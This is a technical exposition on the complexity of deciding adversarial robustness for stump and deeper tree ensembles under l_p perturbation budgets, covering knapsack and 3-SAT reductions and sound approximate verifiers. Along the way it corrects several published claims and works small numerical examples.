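For an ensemble with any number of stumps per feature, an attack can be certified by listing which constant piece of each feature's score function the attacker moves that feature into. The checker finds the distance from the input to each piece, adds up the p-th powers, and checks that the total is at most ε^p, or strictly less if a piece excludes its endpoint nearest the input. It then adds up the scores. When p is a whole number and the thresholds are rational, these steps use exact arithmetic on numbers of polynomial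 length. The attack question is therefore NP-complete for every positive whole number p, which includes the two norms people mostly use, l_1 and l_2.

Membership in NP is less clear for fractional p. With p = 1/2, the checker has to decide whether a sum of square roots is at most a given number. Whether this can be done in polynomial time is an open problem, as Elder (2026) notes in *Square-root comparison, Turnpike, and exact semidefinite feasibility*. The sum can be extremely close to a whole number without being equal to it, and nobody has proved that a polynomial number of digits is always enough to tell the two apart. The problem has been open since 1976 and is not even known to be in NP, according to Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026) in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets*. *Convexity is overrated* still listed its membership in NP as open in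 November 2026.

The stump problem contains the square-root problem, so a better checking algorithm for stumps would not avoid the difficulty. Suppose n stumps have thresholds at the whole numbers a_1, …, a_n, and each lowers the score by 1 when the attacker reaches its threshold. If the score starts at n − 1/2, the attacker has to reach every threshold. With ε = N², an l_1/2 attack exists exactly when √a_1 + … + √a_n ≤ N. A proof that the attack question is in NP for p = 1/2 would therefore settle an open problem. Cube roots give the same result for p = 1/3.

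The problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, for every p between zero and infinity. It is NP-complete for whole-number p, but for p = 1/2 it is NP-complete only if the input lists the p-th powers of the distances and of ε as fractions, so that checking a solution doesn't require computing roots. The published statement that the problem is NP-complete for every p in this range therefore needs a qualification.

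The NP-complete question is whether an attack exists. Whether the input is robust is the opposite question and belongs to coNP, the class of problems in which a "no" answer has easily checked evidence. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025) makes this distinction and proves its robustness problem coNP-complete. An attacker can prove success by providing δ, but if every robust stump ensemble had an equally short and checkable proof of robustness, NP would equal coNP, which few researchers expect. In the worst case, then, checking someone else's robustness certificate may be no easier than computing it again.

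### Which ingredients cause the hardness

The reduction uses one stump per feature, so the hardness comes from how much of the shared budget each change uses and how much it shifts the ensemble's output, not from deep trees or features that interact inside the model.

| Setting | Cost of a change | Gain for the attacker | How to find the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps, l_infinity | none, if the threshold is within ε | unequal | take every affordable gain |
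| Stumps, l_0 | 1 for each feature | unequal | sort by gain |
| Separately attackable trees with equal votes, l_p | unequal | 1 for each vote | sort by cost |
| Linear score, l_p | depends on the distance moved | proportional to the distance moved | dual norm |
| Stumps, l_p | unequal | unequal, all or nothing | knapsack |

If all threshold crossings use the same amount of the budget, or all do the same damage, the attacker can rank them once and work down the list. This also works if the crossings that use less of the budget always do more damage. It can fail when a more damaging crossing uses more of the budget. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, give an example with a single regression tree. Adding 1 to one feature raises the tree's output from 0.2 to 0.3, while adding 5 to another raises it to 0.8. The better choice depends on what the attacker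 could do to the other trees with the remaining budget.

The hardness also depends on gains being all or nothing. A stump gives nothing until the feature reaches its threshold, so the most an l_1 attacker can gain in the example is 10. If the attacker could go four fifths of the way to threshold B and collect four fifths of its value, it would gain 7 + 4 = 11, and that difference of 1 decides whether the input in the example is robust. With partial gains like this, taking the thresholds with the most value per unit of perturbation first would always be optimal.

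The problem remains hard even when every threshold offers practically the same gain per unit of budget, so that ranking thresholds by this ratio doesn't help. Calzavara and colleagues use stumps of this kind to reduce from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a list of whole numbers add up to exactly G. For each number s, a stump with its threshold at s adds s to the score, and the attacker has an l_1 budget of G and needs a gain of G. Every feature starts at 1/(m + 1) instead of 0, where m is the number of stumps. This leaves the attacker enough budget to step just past thresholds that add up to G, but never enough to pass thresholds that add up to G + 1. The attack therefore succeeds exactly when some subset adds up to G.

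The published extension of this argument to larger p contains an error. It replaces each threshold and gain s by s^p, and the target G by G^p, so it tests whether a subset of the powers adds up to G^p instead of whether a subset of the original numbers adds up to G. For the numbers 3 and 4, the target 5 and p = 2, it produces an ensemble that an attacker can defeat because 9 + 16 = 25, although no subset of {3, 4} adds up to 5. Keeping the gains at s and setting the thresholds to rounded roots, as in the reduction from knapsack, gives a correct proof.

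A model with few distinct gains is still manageable to verify. Suppose a hundred stumps, each on its own feature, have only three different gains. Within each group of stumps with equal gain, the attacker first crosses the thresholds that need the smallest perturbations, so a verifier only has to try each possible number of crossings per group. That makes at most about 40,000 combinations, compared with 10^30 for arbitrary gains.

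### How much the theorem rules out

Knapsack is weakly NP-complete, because a pseudo-polynomial dynamic programming table solves it quickly when the weights or the values are small whole numbers. Verifiers for stumps can use the same kind of table, indexed by the amount of budget used.

*Bounded Knapsack in Truly Subquadratic Time* (Zhou, 2026) gives an algorithm that solves knapsack with n items in about n + m^1.961 time, where m is the smaller of the largest item weight and the largest item value. Earlier exact methods needed about n + m² time. A standard conjecture had implied that no method could lower the exponent 2 by a fixed amount, but faster algorithms for a related problem, 3SUM, removed that obstacle in 2026.

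The speedup is small for a verifier. If distances have three decimals and no cost exceeds 1,000, m^1.961 is about 760,000 and m² is 1,000,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The new algorithm is also randomized and finds the optimum only with high probability. If it missed the best set, the verifier could certify an input that an attacker can defeat, so the older deterministic methods are a safer basis for a proof. Both kinds of algorithm assume that each feature offers one choice. If a feature has several thresholds, the problem becomes a variant in which the attacker picks at most one option per feature.

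The size of the numbers depends on p. Squaring a distance with three decimals gives a number with six, so a budget of ε = 1 is 1,000 units under l_1 and 1,000,000 under l_2. Under l_0 the numbers are always small, since no attacker can change more than d features. For boosted ensembles whose trees can be attacked separately, the table of Calzavara and colleagues needs at most d + 1 columns under l_0, so their method takes polynomial time. They state that verification under l_0 is NP-hard even for these ensembles, which cannot be right unless P equals NP. Their reduction for l_0 creates s features for each number s, which is exponential in the number of digits of s.

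Knapsack also has fully polynomial approximation schemes. Such a scheme takes an accuracy a and returns a set whose value is at least the optimum divided by 1 + a, in time polynomial in the input length and in 1/a. The first, from 1975, took time proportional to (1/a)^4, and the fastest deterministic ones take about (1/a)^2. *A Note on Truly Subquadratic Time FPTAS for Knapsack* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026) reports these times and lowers the exponent to 1.981 with a randomized method.

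A verifier can turn such a result into a sound bound. If the scheme finds a set that lowers the score by L, no attack lowers it by more than (1 + a)L. In the four-threshold example with a = 0.04, the scheme has to return B and C, because the next best set gains only 7. The bound is then 10.4, below the starting score of 10.5, so the verifier certifies the input. With a = 0.1, the bound is 11 and the verifier cannot decide. Certification therefore takes little computation for inputs with a comfortable margin, and more as the worst score gets closer to zero. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can approximate the worst margin itself to within a fixed factor, because that would reveal its sign.

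The theorem also covers only the worst case. Wang and colleagues ran a complete verifier, which can take exponential time, on ensembles of 20 stumps under l_1, and it averaged at most 0.11 seconds per input on each of the five datasets. Twenty stumps allow only about a million combinations, so these runs are weak evidence of how long the verifier would take on ensembles of several hundred.

All of this assumes that P ≠ NP. Basu and Sabin (2026) point out in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that even a proof of P = NP might not come with an algorithm fast enough to use.

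Newer complexity results for ensembles mostly concern other limits on the attacker. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) surveys the search for small changes that alter a prediction. It finds the problem hard for ensembles, but almost all the results it covers assume binary features. A change to a binary feature always has size 1, so Σ|δ_j|^p is the number of changed features, whatever p is. Every change therefore uses the same amount of the budget, whereas stump ensembles are hard to verify because changes can use different amounts.

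*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) proves that finding the fewest features to change is NP-complete for tree ensembles, even when every tree has a small fixed size. Sorting solves the same problem for stumps, so the hardness in that result comes from trees that test several features. Bassan and colleagues study additive models, which are closer to the stump problem, and find another case of weak hardness. When each feature has a few possible values, counting the inputs that keep a given label is hard in general but takes pseudo-polynomial time, so coarser coefficients make it tractable. They do not consider an l_p budget.

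## Certifying a stump ensemble under an l_p budget

A polynomial-time verifier for stump ensembles under l_1 or l_2 has to use a lower bound on the worst score. Several such bounds are quick to compute, and they differ in how many robust inputs they fail to certify. The four-threshold example with an l_1 budget of 1 is a good test for comparing them, because the input is robust but its worst score is only 0.5.

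### The box bound

The l_p ball lies inside the l_infinity box of the same ε, so the worst score over the box is a lower bound on the worst score over the ball. A verifier can therefore run Andriushchenko and Hein's exact l_infinity computation and certify the input if the result is positive. In the example, all four thresholds lie within a distance of 1, so the bound subtracts all four losses. The result is 10.5 − 20 = −9.5, which is negative, so the verifier cannot certify the input.

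The box bound gets looser as more features come within reach. If a hundred features each have a threshold at distance ε/2, an l_1 attacker can cross two of them and an l_2 attacker four, but the box bound subtracts all hundred losses. When ε is small, few thresholds are within reach and the box bound may be exact. It takes so little compute that it makes sense to try it first.

### The price bound

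The box bound ignores the shared budget completely. A better bound lets the attacker overspend, but at a price. For some λ ≥ 0, the verifier adds λ to the score for every unit of budget the attacker uses and subtracts λε^p at the end:

G ≥ −λε^p + Σ_j min over |δ_j| ≤ ε of [ y·g_j(x_j + δ_j) + λ|δ_j|^p ]

A perturbation within the budget has Σ|δ_j|^p ≤ ε^p, so the two terms containing λ together never raise its score. The minimum on the right also covers perturbations outside the ball, which can only lower it. The bound therefore holds for every λ ≥ 0, so a poor choice of λ never produces a false certificate, though it can make the bound too loose to certify a robust input.

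The penalty splits the problem by feature again, because each term in the sum depends on only one δ_j. This technique is called Lagrangian relaxation. *Predicting Accurate Lagrangian Multipliers for Mixed Integer Linear Programs* (2023) applies it to a network flow problem, where relaxing one group of constraints leaves a small separate problem for each link.

In the example, crossing a threshold is worthwhile only if the loss it causes is greater than λ times the distance to the threshold. The table shows what each threshold still contributes at four values of λ.

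| λ | A | B | C | D | Price of the whole budget | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 | −9.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 5 | −3.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | −0.5 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | −1.5 |

A Lagrange multiplier of zero gives the box bound, so the bound from the best multiplier is never worse than the box bound. Here the best multiplier is 10 and gives a bound of −0.5, which is still not enough for a certificate.

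The best price bound equals the answer to the fractional knapsack problem, in which the attacker may cross part of a threshold for part of its loss. Suppose each feature has one stump, with cost c_j (the p-th power of its distance) and loss v_j, and the verifier has dropped every threshold farther away than ε. At price λ, the bound on the total loss is

U(λ) = λε^p + Σ_j max(0, v_j − λc_j).

As λ rises, the first term grows at the rate ε^p, and the sum shrinks at a rate equal to the total c_i of the thresholds with v_i/c_i > λ. U therefore falls while that total exceeds ε^p and rises once it is below ε^p. If the thresholds are ranked by v_i/c_i, largest first, and s is the first one that no longer fits in the budget, then U is smallest at λ = v_s/c_s. There it equals the losses of all the thresholds ranked before s plus the remaining budget times v_s/c_s. An attacker who crosses thresholds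 in that order and takes the fraction of s that fits gains the same amount. In the example, this is 11, from A and four fifths of B.

The verifier can avoid searching for λ by sorting the thresholds by loss per unit of budget used and filling the budget in that order, which takes O(T log T) time. When a feature has several thresholds, the verifier must first discard the options that are not the best choice for that feature at any λ, and then sort the steps between the remaining options.

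When each feature has one threshold, a lemma in *Integrality Gaps of Linear and Semi-definite Programming Relaxations for Knapsack* (2010) limits how far the price bound can fall below the true worst score. If every item fits in the knapsack on its own, the fractional optimum exceeds the greedy solution by at most the largest single value. The greedy solution is a real attack, so the true worst loss lies between the two. The price bound therefore certifies every input whose worst score is greater than the largest loss that any one feature can cause.

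The bound is therefore strong for an ensemble of several hundred stumps on different features, each with a small share of the score. It is weaker with four thresholds, or twenty, because one feature can then decide the outcome. The greedy solution is itself an attack, and if it succeeds, the input is not robust. Only inputs that neither the bound nor the greedy attack settles need a slower method.

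### An exact table for whole-number distances

Dynamic programming builds the answer to a large problem from a table of answers to smaller ones. For stumps, the verifier goes through the features one at a time and records the worst score the attacker can reach with each amount of budget. In the example every distance is a multiple of 0.1, so eleven amounts, from 0 to 1.0, are enough. The table groups neighbouring amounts that have the same entries.

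| Features seen so far | 0 to 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 to 3 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| all four | 10.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

Each new entry is the lower of two scores. For feature 3 and a budget of 1.0, the attacker can either leave the feature alone and keep the 3.5 from the row above, or spend 0.5 on threshold C and have 0.5 left for the first two features. The row above gives a score of 5.5 for that remaining budget, and crossing C lowers that score to 0.5. The last entry of the last row is the true worst score, 0.5, so the verifier certifies the input.

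If a feature has several thresholds, the verifier compares one option per threshold but allows only one of them for that feature. Calzavara and colleagues use the same kind of table for boosted trees, with one choice of leaf per tree. Their method requires a condition on the trees that ensures an attack on one tree does not affect another. Stumps grouped by feature satisfy this condition automatically.

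The table is exact only if every distance and the budget are multiples of one unit. A trained model can have thresholds with many decimal places, and each extra place makes the table ten times as wide.

### Rounding to a grid without losing soundness

Wang and colleagues keep the table small by choosing a grid step ν and recording the worst score only for the budgets ν, 2ν, …, Pν, where P is the smallest whole number with Pν > ε. They write C(bν, j) for the lowest value that feature j's part of the score can take when the feature moves by less than bν. The table then follows the rule

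D(aν, j+1) = min over b = 1, …, a of [ D((a − b + 1)ν, j) + C(bν, j+1) ],

and D(Pν, d) is the bound on the worst score.

The "+1" keeps the method sound. A feature that moves by 0.5 on a grid of 0.2 needs b = 3, because 0.5 is less than 0.6 but not less than 0.4. Without the "+1", the rule would count this move as 3 steps, or 0.6. Two such moves fit in a budget of 1, but the table would count them as 1.2 and miss the attack. With the "+1", the rule counts b − 1 steps (0.4 here), which is never more than the real move.

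The table therefore includes every attack in the l_1 ball. The perturbation amounts recorded for such an attack add up to a whole number of steps and to no more than ε, so they total at most P − 1 steps, which is the table's limit. The table may also include combinations whose true size exceeds ε, but these can only lower the bound.

The paper defines C in two ways that differ at the grid points. In the verification rule, the feature moves by strictly less than bν, so a threshold exactly k steps away needs b = k + 1 and costs the full k steps. In the training formula, the feature may move by bν itself, so b = k is enough and the charge is k − 1 steps. Both versions are sound, but the training version gives away a whole step whenever a threshold lies on the grid, as all four do in the example:

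| Threshold | True distance | Charge with ν = 0.1 | Charge with ν = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.49 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.89 |

With ν = 0.1, A and B together require 0.9, so the loss in the table is 12, the bound is −1.5, and the verifier cannot certify the input. With ν = 0.01, A and B require 1.08 and no longer fit within the budget. B and C are then the best choice, the bound is 0.5, and the verifier certifies the input.

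With ν = 0.1, the strict version would also have returned 0.5, but only because the distances are multiples of 0.1. If A's threshold were at 0.599, the strict version would round it down to 0.5, accept A and B together with a total of 1.0, and return −1.5 as well.

The slack follows from the same accounting. In either version, a feature's real move exceeds its charge by at most ν, and the charges add up to at most ε. A combination that moves k features past thresholds therefore really costs at most ε + kν. Writing G(r) for the true worst score at l_1 radius r,

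G(ε + kν) ≤ bound ≤ G(ε),

where k is the number of relevant features, meaning those with a threshold in reach that lowers the score. The verifier certifies every input that is robust at the slightly larger radius ε + kν. The cheapest successful attack in the example is A with B, which costs 1.1 and moves two features, so any ν below 0.05 is fine enough.

To keep the slack below a fraction a of the radius, the verifier can choose ν = aε/k, which gives a table about k/a columns wide. With 20 relevant features and a slack of 5%, the table has 400 columns. In the knapsack literature, a scheme that may slightly exceed the weight limit is called a weak approximation. Chen and colleagues, in their note on knapsack schemes, cite one that takes about n + (1/a)^1.75 time for n items.

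The methods also differ in the largest radius at which they can certify the example. The grid rows use the training version of C.

| Method | Bound at ε = 1 | Certifies for every ε below |
|---|---|---|
| box | −9.5 | 0.60 |
| grid, ν = 0.1 | −1.5 | 0.90 |
| price | −0.5 | 0.95 |
| grid, ν = 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.08 |
| exact | 0.5 | 1.10 |

So a coarse grid can give a weaker bound than the price bound, which takes less computation. Since all these bounds are sound, a verifier can compute more than one and keep the highest.

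### Other values of p

The printed rule subtracts distances from the budget, which is correct only for l_1. After a move of δ under l_2, the remaining radius is √(ε² − δ²), not ε − δ. With an l_2 radius, the printed rule bounds the score only over the l_1 ball, which is smaller than the l_2 ball, so the certificate can be false. In the example with ε = 1, the printed rule on a fine grid returns 0.5, but an l_2 attacker can bring the score down to −6.5. For p below 1, the l_p ball lies inside the l_1 ball, so the rule stays sound but gives a looser bound than necessary.

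Measuring the budget in p-th powers fixes this. The table then runs from 0 to ε^p, a move of δ_j uses |δ_j|^p of the budget, rounded down to the grid, and the verifier certifies every input that is robust at radius (ε^p + kν)^(1/p). Wang and colleagues do subtract p-th powers in their method for training deeper trees. For their table, Calzavara and colleagues explicitly round the p-th powers of the distances down and the p-th power of the budget up. They note that this occasionally flags a robust input but never misses an attack.

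The grid has to be finer under l_2 than under l_1. With ε = 0.3, the l_2 budget is 0.09, so a step of 0.005 gives 18 steps where l_1 has 60. Any move that uses less than one step of the budget counts as zero, and under l_2 that includes crossing any threshold closer than √0.005, or about 0.07. In an image model with many nearby thresholds, these moves alone could use up the margin.

### Counting the operations

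Wang and colleagues give the running time as O(Pd + T) for d features and T stumps, which is too low for the rule they print. Filling one entry requires comparing up to P values of b, so each feature takes P(P + 1)/2 comparisons, and the total grows with P²d.

An implementation can save most of this work, because C changes only where the feature reaches another threshold. The paper's training section includes the same observation. A feature with m stumps has at most m + 1 different options, so the verifier needs about P(T + d) comparisons. It can also skip every feature that no stump uses. The printed O(Pd + T) is right when no feature has more than a fixed number of stumps, but not in general. With 1,000 stumps on 10 features and P = 100, the formula gives about 2,000 operations, while the threshold method takes about 101,000 and the direct rule takes 50,500.

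For image models the numbers stay small. With 20 stumps and P = 61, the threshold method takes at most 2,440 comparisons per input.

### What the experiment measured

Wang and colleagues compared the grid method under l_1 with exact integer programming, which also handles deeper trees. They used the same five l_infinity-trained ensembles of 20 stumps as in their l_0 test. Their paper labels the radius in this comparison as an l_infinity radius, but most of the exact errors reappear in its training results next to an l_1 radius of the same size. The box column below gives the l_infinity errors they report separately for these models.

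| Dataset | ε | ν | Box | Grid | Exact | Grid time | Exact time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 0.01 | 10.94% | 10.94% | 10.94% | 0.00025 s | 0.030 s |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 35.06% | 35.06% | 35.06% | 0.0004 s | 0.017 s |
| Fashion-MNIST shoes | 0.1 | 0.005 | 11.35% | 10.55% | 10.45% | 0.0013 s | 0.105 s |
| MNIST 1 vs. 5 | 0.3 | 0.005 | 4.09% | 3.35% | 3.30% | 0.0013 s | 0.11 s |
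| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 0.3 | 0.005 | 8.63% | 9.69% | 9.64% | 0.0012 s | 0.099 s |

The grid method was 40 to 120 times as fast and almost as precise. The MNIST test set has 2,027 images of a 1 or a 5, so the difference between 3.35% and 3.30% is a single image. The guarantee alone does not imply so small a loss. For Fashion-MNIST, 20 relevant features and a step of 0.005 allow a slack of 0.1, as large as ε itself, yet the grid's result was only a tenth of a percentage point worse. Few inputs have many thresholds within reach at once, and even fewer have a worst score close enough to zero for the slack to matter.

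The result is less impressive next to the box column. On the two medical datasets the box bound already gives the exact error, and on Fashion-MNIST and MNIST 1 vs. 5 it is within a percentage point. These models had learned to be robust over the whole box at this radius, so an l_1 verifier could improve little on the box bound. The price bound is never looser than the box bound, so its error would lie between the box error and the exact one. A larger l_1 radius would be a harder test. With ε = 1 on images whose pixels run from 0 to 1, the box lets the attacker set every pixel to any value, so only a method that accounts for the shared budget could give a useful bound.

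In the box column, the l_infinity error for MNIST 2 vs. 6 is 8.63%, which is lower than the exact l_1 error of 9.64%. Every l_1 attack is also an l_infinity attack of the same radius, so a single model cannot have a lower l_infinity error than l_1 error. Either one of the numbers is wrong or they belong to different models.

Integer programming needs only about a tenth of a second for models this small, so the grid method saves little time on a single certificate. The speed matters more in training, where the verifier runs repeatedly on every example. Calzavara and colleagues give some evidence for larger models. On 500 test inputs from the Webspam dataset with an l_1 budget of 0.004, their knapsack table took 5 seconds on a model they had trained to be easy to verify, while integer programming took 424 seconds on a conventional ensemble with the same number of trees and nodes. Part of the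 gain therefore comes from the model rather than the table.

### A table indexed by loss instead of budget

The grid method rounds distances and keeps scores exact, while the classical approximation scheme for knapsack does the opposite. Ciccarelli and Furini (2026), in *A tight 1/3-approximation algorithm and fully polynomial-time approximation schemes*, describe it as a table of the smallest weight that achieves each total value. For a stump ensemble, the table holds the smallest budget needed to cause each total loss. In the example, losses of 5, 7, 10 and 12 need budgets of 0.5, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.1, respectively. The largest loss within the budget is 10, which leaves a score of 0.5.

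This table is exact when the losses are whole numbers, and small when those numbers are small. Otherwise, the scheme rounds each loss down to a multiple of μ = a·v_max/n, where n is the number of relevant features, v_max is the largest single loss and a is the accuracy. The table then has at most n²/a columns. Rounding lowers each feature's loss by less than μ, so it lowers the total by less than a·v_max. Since the attacker can always cause a loss of v_max by changing one feature, the scheme finds an attack whose loss is at least (1 − a) times the true worst loss.

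A verifier needs an upper limit on the damage, and the simplest way to get one is to round the losses up. The largest total in the table that fits the budget is then a sound limit, and it exceeds the true maximum damage by at most a·v_max. With a = 0.04, the step in the example is 0.07, the losses of B and C each round up to 5.04, and the bound is 10.5 − 10.08 = 0.42, so the verifier certifies the input.

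With one threshold per feature, the price bound can certify any input whose worst score exceeds v_max, while the loss table lowers that threshold on the score to a·v_max. This improvement requires about n³/a table updates. For 20 relevant features and a = 0.01, that is 800,000 updates, far more than the few thousand comparisons the grid method made in the MNIST experiment.

The loss table has two advantages that may justify the extra computation. It stores distances as sums of p-th powers, so the same table works for any p without a grid on the budget, provided the code rounds those sums down. It is also exact with a step of 0.01 if every leaf value of the model is a multiple of 0.01. Someone who controls the model can round its leaf values after training, then certify and deploy the rounded version.

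When features have several thresholds, the verifier must solve a multiple-choice knapsack problem. Ciccarelli and Furini credit Lawler with an approximation scheme for this problem. The randomised scheme by Chen and colleagues checks its intermediate results, so every solution it keeps is valid, but like other randomised knapsack methods, it can miss a better one.

### Signs of a bad certificate

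If a certificate appears only at a smaller grid step ν, it is valid as long as the rounding is sound, and the coarser run failed because of its grid, not because the model lacked robustness. This happens in the example, which has no certificate at ν = 0.1 but has one at 0.01. If halving ν still lowers the verified error, the error at the original ν was too high, and comparing two models at that ν may rank them by how their thresholds happen to fall on the grid. Published verified errors should therefore include the value of ν used.

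It is more serious if a certificate disappears on the finer grid. Halving ν can't lower the bound under sound rounding, so this points to an error in the code, most likely that distances are being rounded up. Suppose the example starts at a score of 9.5, so that B and C defeat it. Rounding up on a grid of 0.2 turns both distances into 0.6, and B and C no longer fit in the budget. The best remaining attack is A, which leaves a score of 2.5, so the verifier issues a false certificate. At ν = 0.1 the distances are exact, B and C fit, and the score falls to −0.5.

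Floating-point arithmetic can cause the same error on a smaller scale. In standard double precision, 0.8 − 0.7 comes out slightly above 0.1. Code that computes distances this way should subtract a little more than the possible rounding error before it divides by ν.

Reporting an attack's result as a certificate is also a mistake, because certification needs a lower bound on G and an attack gives an upper bound. Greedy search, an approximation scheme and an integer-programming solver that runs out of time all return a perturbation, and the resulting score is an upper bound on G. Approximation schemes and solvers can also provide a lower bound, which can support a certificate.

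A user can test someone else's verifier by attacking the inputs it certified. If any attack within the budget brings a score below the certified bound, the verifier is unsound. For an ensemble of 20 stumps, the user can also try every combination of thresholds to find the true worst score and compare it with the bound.

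## Certifying ensembles of deeper trees

A tree of depth two or more can test several features on the way to a leaf, so its score does not split into a separate term for each feature, as a stump ensemble's does. For ensembles of such trees, deciding whether an attack exists is NP-complete even under l_infinity, and the l_infinity box loses the advantage it has for stumps. The norm still determines which combinations of leaves the attacker can reach, so it affects the choice of verifier and how tight its bounds are.

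### Encoding 3-SAT in the trees

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) proved the hardness result in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* by encoding 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete logic problem, as a tree ensemble. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true-or-false values to variables makes every clause in a list true. Each clause joins three variables, or their negations, with "or".

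The ensemble has one feature per variable and one tree per clause. A feature above 0.5 stands for "true", and any other value stands for "false". For example, in a problem with 13 clauses, the clause "x_0 or not x_1 or x_2" is false only when x_0 is false, x_1 is true and x_2 is false. Its tree tests the three features in turn. As soon as one differs from this combination, the path ends in a leaf with the value 1. The path on which all three match ends in a leaf with the value −13.

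If an assignment makes all 13 clauses true, every tree returns 1 and the score is 13. If it makes a clause false, that clause's tree returns −13 and the other twelve add at most 12, so the score is at most −1. Some input therefore has a positive score exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

This argument does not use distance. We get a verification problem by setting every feature of the input to 0, giving it the correct label −1, and making the ball large enough to contain every assignment. With d variables, ε = 1 is enough for l_infinity, ε = d is enough for every finite p ≥ 1, and an l_0 attacker needs at most d changes. If the score at the input is already positive, the all-false assignment is a solution and there is nothing left to decide. The problem is no easier for small ε, because dividing all the thresholds and ε by a thousand leaves it unchanged.

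Wang and colleagues say this result covers trees of depth two, but a clause with three variables needs depth three. A similar reduction from MAX-2-SAT shows that depth two is also hard. MAX-2-SAT asks whether some assignment makes at least k of a list of two-variable clauses true. Each tree returns 1 if its clause is true and 0 otherwise. Subtracting k − 1/2 from the total makes the score positive exactly when at least k clauses are true.

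The 3-SAT reduction also rules out a kind of approximation that works for stumps. Under an l_1 budget, the grid method certifies every input of a stump ensemble that is robust at a slightly larger radius. For deeper trees under l_infinity, no sound polynomial-time verifier can certify every input that is robust at a thousand times the radius, unless P equals NP. Such a verifier would decide 3-SAT. If the 3-SAT problem has no solution, no input anywhere has the other label, so the verifier would have to certify the input it is given. If the problem has a solution, a sound verifier must not certify that input. In this respect, deeper trees under l_infinity are harder to verify than stumps under l_1.

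Verification stays easy when the attacker may change only one feature. Kantchelian and colleagues give a fast algorithm for finding the most damaging such change. It walks down each tree, tracking which feature would have to change, and to what interval, to reach the current node. It abandons a branch once two features would have to change. It then combines the results from all the trees and picks the feature and interval with the largest effect on the score, in O(m log m) time for an ensemble with m nodes. Kantchelian and colleagues repeat this step to build a greedy l_0 attack, but when only one change is allowed, the first step already gives the true worst score, so it is also a complete verifier. Allowing two changes takes much more computation, because a thousand trees of depth four can have 15,000 thresholds, which make over 100 million pairs.

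### When one input can reach several leaves

To find the worst score, a verifier must determine which combinations of leaves, one from each tree, a single input can reach. Chen and colleagues use the fact that if every two boxes in a list overlap, all of them share a common point.

The proof handles each feature separately. On a given feature, each box is an interval, open on the left and closed on the right. The interval whose left end is furthest to the right overlaps every other interval, so every right end lies beyond that left end. The stretch from there to the smallest right end therefore belongs to all the intervals. Choosing a value from this stretch for each feature gives a point in all the boxes.

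An l_infinity ball is a box, so the property also applies to it. If every two leaves overlap and each leaf meets the ball, some input in the ball reaches all of them.

For l_1 and l_2 this fails with only two leaves. With input (0, 0), ε = 1, and leaf boxes x_1 ≥ 0.8 and x_2 ≥ 0.8, each box is 0.8 from the input and so intersects both the l_1 and l_2 balls. The boxes overlap where both features are at least 0.8, but the nearest point of that region, (0.8, 0.8), lies outside both balls, so the attacker can reach either leaf but not both at once. The same happens under l_0 when the attacker may change only one feature.

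A verifier that checked only pairs would still be sound, because it would admit every combination the attacker can reach, but it would fail to certify some robust inputs.

### Merging trees level by level

Chen and colleagues turn verification into a graph problem. Each leaf whose box intersects the perturbation ball becomes a node, and an edge joins two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. A clique is a set of nodes in which every pair shares an edge. With K trees, a clique of K nodes contains one leaf from each tree, and under l_infinity these cliques correspond exactly to the joint outputs the attacker can produce. The worst margin is the smallest total leaf value of any such clique.

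If each of the K trees has at most n leaves and there are d features, listing all the cliques takes time of order min(n^K, (2Kn)^d). The first term counts the ways to choose one leaf per tree. The second comes from a theorem about graphs of overlapping boxes, but a simpler count shows why d appears in the exponent. The trees have at most K(n − 1) thresholds in total, which divide the input space into at most (K(n − 1) + 1)^d cells, and the ensemble's score is constant within each cell. For 100 trees with 8 leaves each, n^K is about 10^90, but with two features (2Kn)^d is only 2.56 million. With 784 pixels, the second term is far larger than the first, so the bound is n^K.

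Each cell is a box, and the distance from a point to a box is easy to compute under any norm. So for a small fixed number of features, exact verification also takes polynomial time under l_p.

Most models have too many features and trees for this, so the multi-level method of Chen and colleagues lists cliques only within small groups of trees:

1. Discard every leaf that doesn't meet the ball.
2. Split the trees into groups of two to four.
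3. In each group, list the cliques. Each clique becomes a leaf of one merged tree, whose box is the intersection of the old boxes and whose value is the sum of the old values.
4. Add up the lowest value from each merged tree. This is a lower bound on the worst margin.
5. If the bound is not positive, group the merged trees and repeat.

Within a group, the algorithm first lists the overlapping pairs from two trees, treats each pair as a single box, and compares only those boxes with the third tree. Merging until one tree is left makes the bound exact but can take exponential time. Stopping at any earlier level still gives a sound bound.

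Three small trees show how this works. The input is (0, 0), the correct label is +1 and ε is 1.

| Tree | Output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 if feature 1 is below 0.8, otherwise −1 |
| 2 | 2 if feature 2 is below 0.8, otherwise −1 |
| 3 | −0.5 if feature 1 is below 0.5; otherwise 0 if feature 2 is below 0.5, and 3 if it is not |

The score at the input is 3.5. Adding the lowest output of each tree gives a lower bound of −2.5. Under l_infinity, merging trees 1 and 2 doesn't change this bound, because the attacker can raise both features to 0.8. Merging all three trees raises it, because tree 3 returns −0.5 only when feature 1 is below 0.5, and tree 1 returns −1 only when feature 1 is at least 0.8. The true worst score is 0.5, which the attacker gets by raising only feature 2, so the input is robust.

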